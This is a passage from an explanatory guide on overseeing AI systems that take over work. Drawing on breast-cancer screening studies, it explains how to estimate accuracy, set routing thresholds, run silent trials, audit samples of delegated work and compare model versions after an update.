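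Most of the effort goes into scoring enough work. To estimate a success rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, an organisation needs to score about 250 tasks of each type, or 2,500 for ten types. If a margin of 10 points is enough, about 60 per type will do. The organisation also needs to know how well its own staff do on the same work. Leibig and colleagues could compare the AI with radiologists only because the screening programme had kept each radiologist's decisions. The robotics study is a reason to run these tests in the actual workplace, with the people who will use the system.

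Testing abstention requires counting both the errors the AI avoids by handing tasks back and the tasks it hands back but would have done correctly. For the second count, testers have to make the AI attempt those tasks anyway. They can then choose a threshold by weighing the errors avoided against the extra work for people. In Leibig and colleagues' results, moving from the main thresholds to the more sensitive ones would detect 21 more of the 600 cancers in the imaginary programme. It would also cause about 3,300 more false alarms and require radiologists to read about 18,000 more normal examinations.

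### Rules for who does what

The simplest routing rule assigns whole types of task to the AI or to a person, as when the owner handles all the contracts personally. This rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, but it treats every contract alike. Scoring each case, as in PRAIM and MASAI, can divide the work more finely, but someone has to set the thresholds and keep them right.

Thresholds can fail when a system is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google mammography system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the thresholds. A silent trial like this delays the benefits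 while people do all the work, but it finds such problems before they harm anyone.

People must also be willing to follow the rule. In PRAIM, missing features and incompatible software led radiologists to divide the work in a way nobody had planned. An organisation should therefore budget for making the AI fit the tools people already use. It should also record who handled each case, because Eisemann and colleagues needed that information to correct for the radiologists' choices.

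### Auditing the work that nobody reads

Once people stop reading the cases that go to the AI, they stop noticing its mistakes in them. An organisation can have someone check an unannounced random sample, which takes fairly little effort for ordinary office work. If an assistant normally makes mistakes on 5% of letters, a check of 100 letters will usually reveal a jump to 15%. Reliably detecting a rise to 7% would take a check of about 800 letters.

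Sampling is a poor way to monitor rare failures. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for roughly every 7,700 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. An auditor would need to reread about 23,000 of these examinations to have a 95% chance of including even one such cancer. At 39 seconds each, that would take a radiologist around 250 hours, and a single case would hardly show whether the AI was getting worse. Counting interval cancers, as MASAI did, works better for screening programmes, although it takes two years. Where no such record exists and a rare failure would be disastrous, a person may have to keep reading every case.

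Checking items one at a time can also miss problems with the work as a whole. Ju and Aral found that ads from human-AI teams resembled one another more than ads from human teams did. An auditor might approve every ad without noticing that the firm's advertising had become monotonous.

### Checking again after an update

What an organisation learns about an AI's weak spots applies to a particular version. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara released ten updates to its software, three of which changed the AI models.

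Updating the AI may improve its scoring of only some kinds of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the system used in MASAI on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. A clinic that sends only the examinations with the highest score to a second radiologist would therefore send more of the detectable cancers after the update, but it should not expect to catch more of the interval cancers, which radiologists usually miss.

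To check an update, an organisation can keep a set of tasks with known answers and run both versions on it. This takes fewer tasks than testing each version on a different set, because only the tasks where one version is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 250 invoices, the new version gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. If the organisation had tested each version on a different set of 250 invoices, it could not have distinguished the same four-point drop in accuracy from chance.

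The main expense is keeping the test set up to date as the work changes. The set should also include the types of task that people have kept, since an update may have made the AI better at those. If a supplier replaces models without notice, or withdraws the old version before anyone can compare the two, an organisation may have to return some delegated work to people until it has finished testing, which is possible only if enough of its staff still know how to do that work.
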